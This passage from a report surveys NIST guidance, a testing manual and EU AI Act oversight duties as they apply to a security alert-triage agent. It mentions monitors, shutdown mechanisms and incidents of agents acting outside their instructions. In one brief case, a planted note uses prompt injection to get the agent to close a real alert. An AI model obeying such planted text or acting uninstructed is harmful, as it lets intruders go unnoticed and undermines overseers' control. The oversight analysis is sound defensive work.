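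The manual also requires each programme to have criteria for when to test again after release and a plan for spotting changes in the system or its surroundings. Testers must support monitoring in the field, including ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. These rules would suit the alert company well, but the manual expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The best rules available therefore don't cover an agent built on a language model.

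NIST's work does cover agents, but it is voluntary and much of it is unfinished:

- The key practices of October 2026 deal with incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. (Their title uses "super intelligence" because, as Biometric Update explains, a September executive order made federal agencies adopt that term for AI.) NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though users of such agents may apply them too. Before restarting after an incident, an organisation should check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, as National Law Review summarises.

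- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building a test suited to one organisation's aims. It covers agents among other kinds of AI, and comments closed on 6 October.

- A report on monitoring AI after release, NIST (2026), collects the findings of three workshops and a literature review, including repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

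- The AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

The incident practices define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent, and they count an action that an attacker causes through prompt injection as instructed. If the alert agent closes a real alert because of a planted note, that isn't a control incident under this definition. The distinction helps investigators understand why an agent misbehaved, but the intruder is in the network either way, so the alert company's own forms should record both uninstructed actions and those caused by prompt injection.

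The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a catch rate or any other measure of whether oversight works, so a test with seeded errors would be a sensible way to produce evidence that it does.

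These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The alert agent probably won't be covered even then, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.
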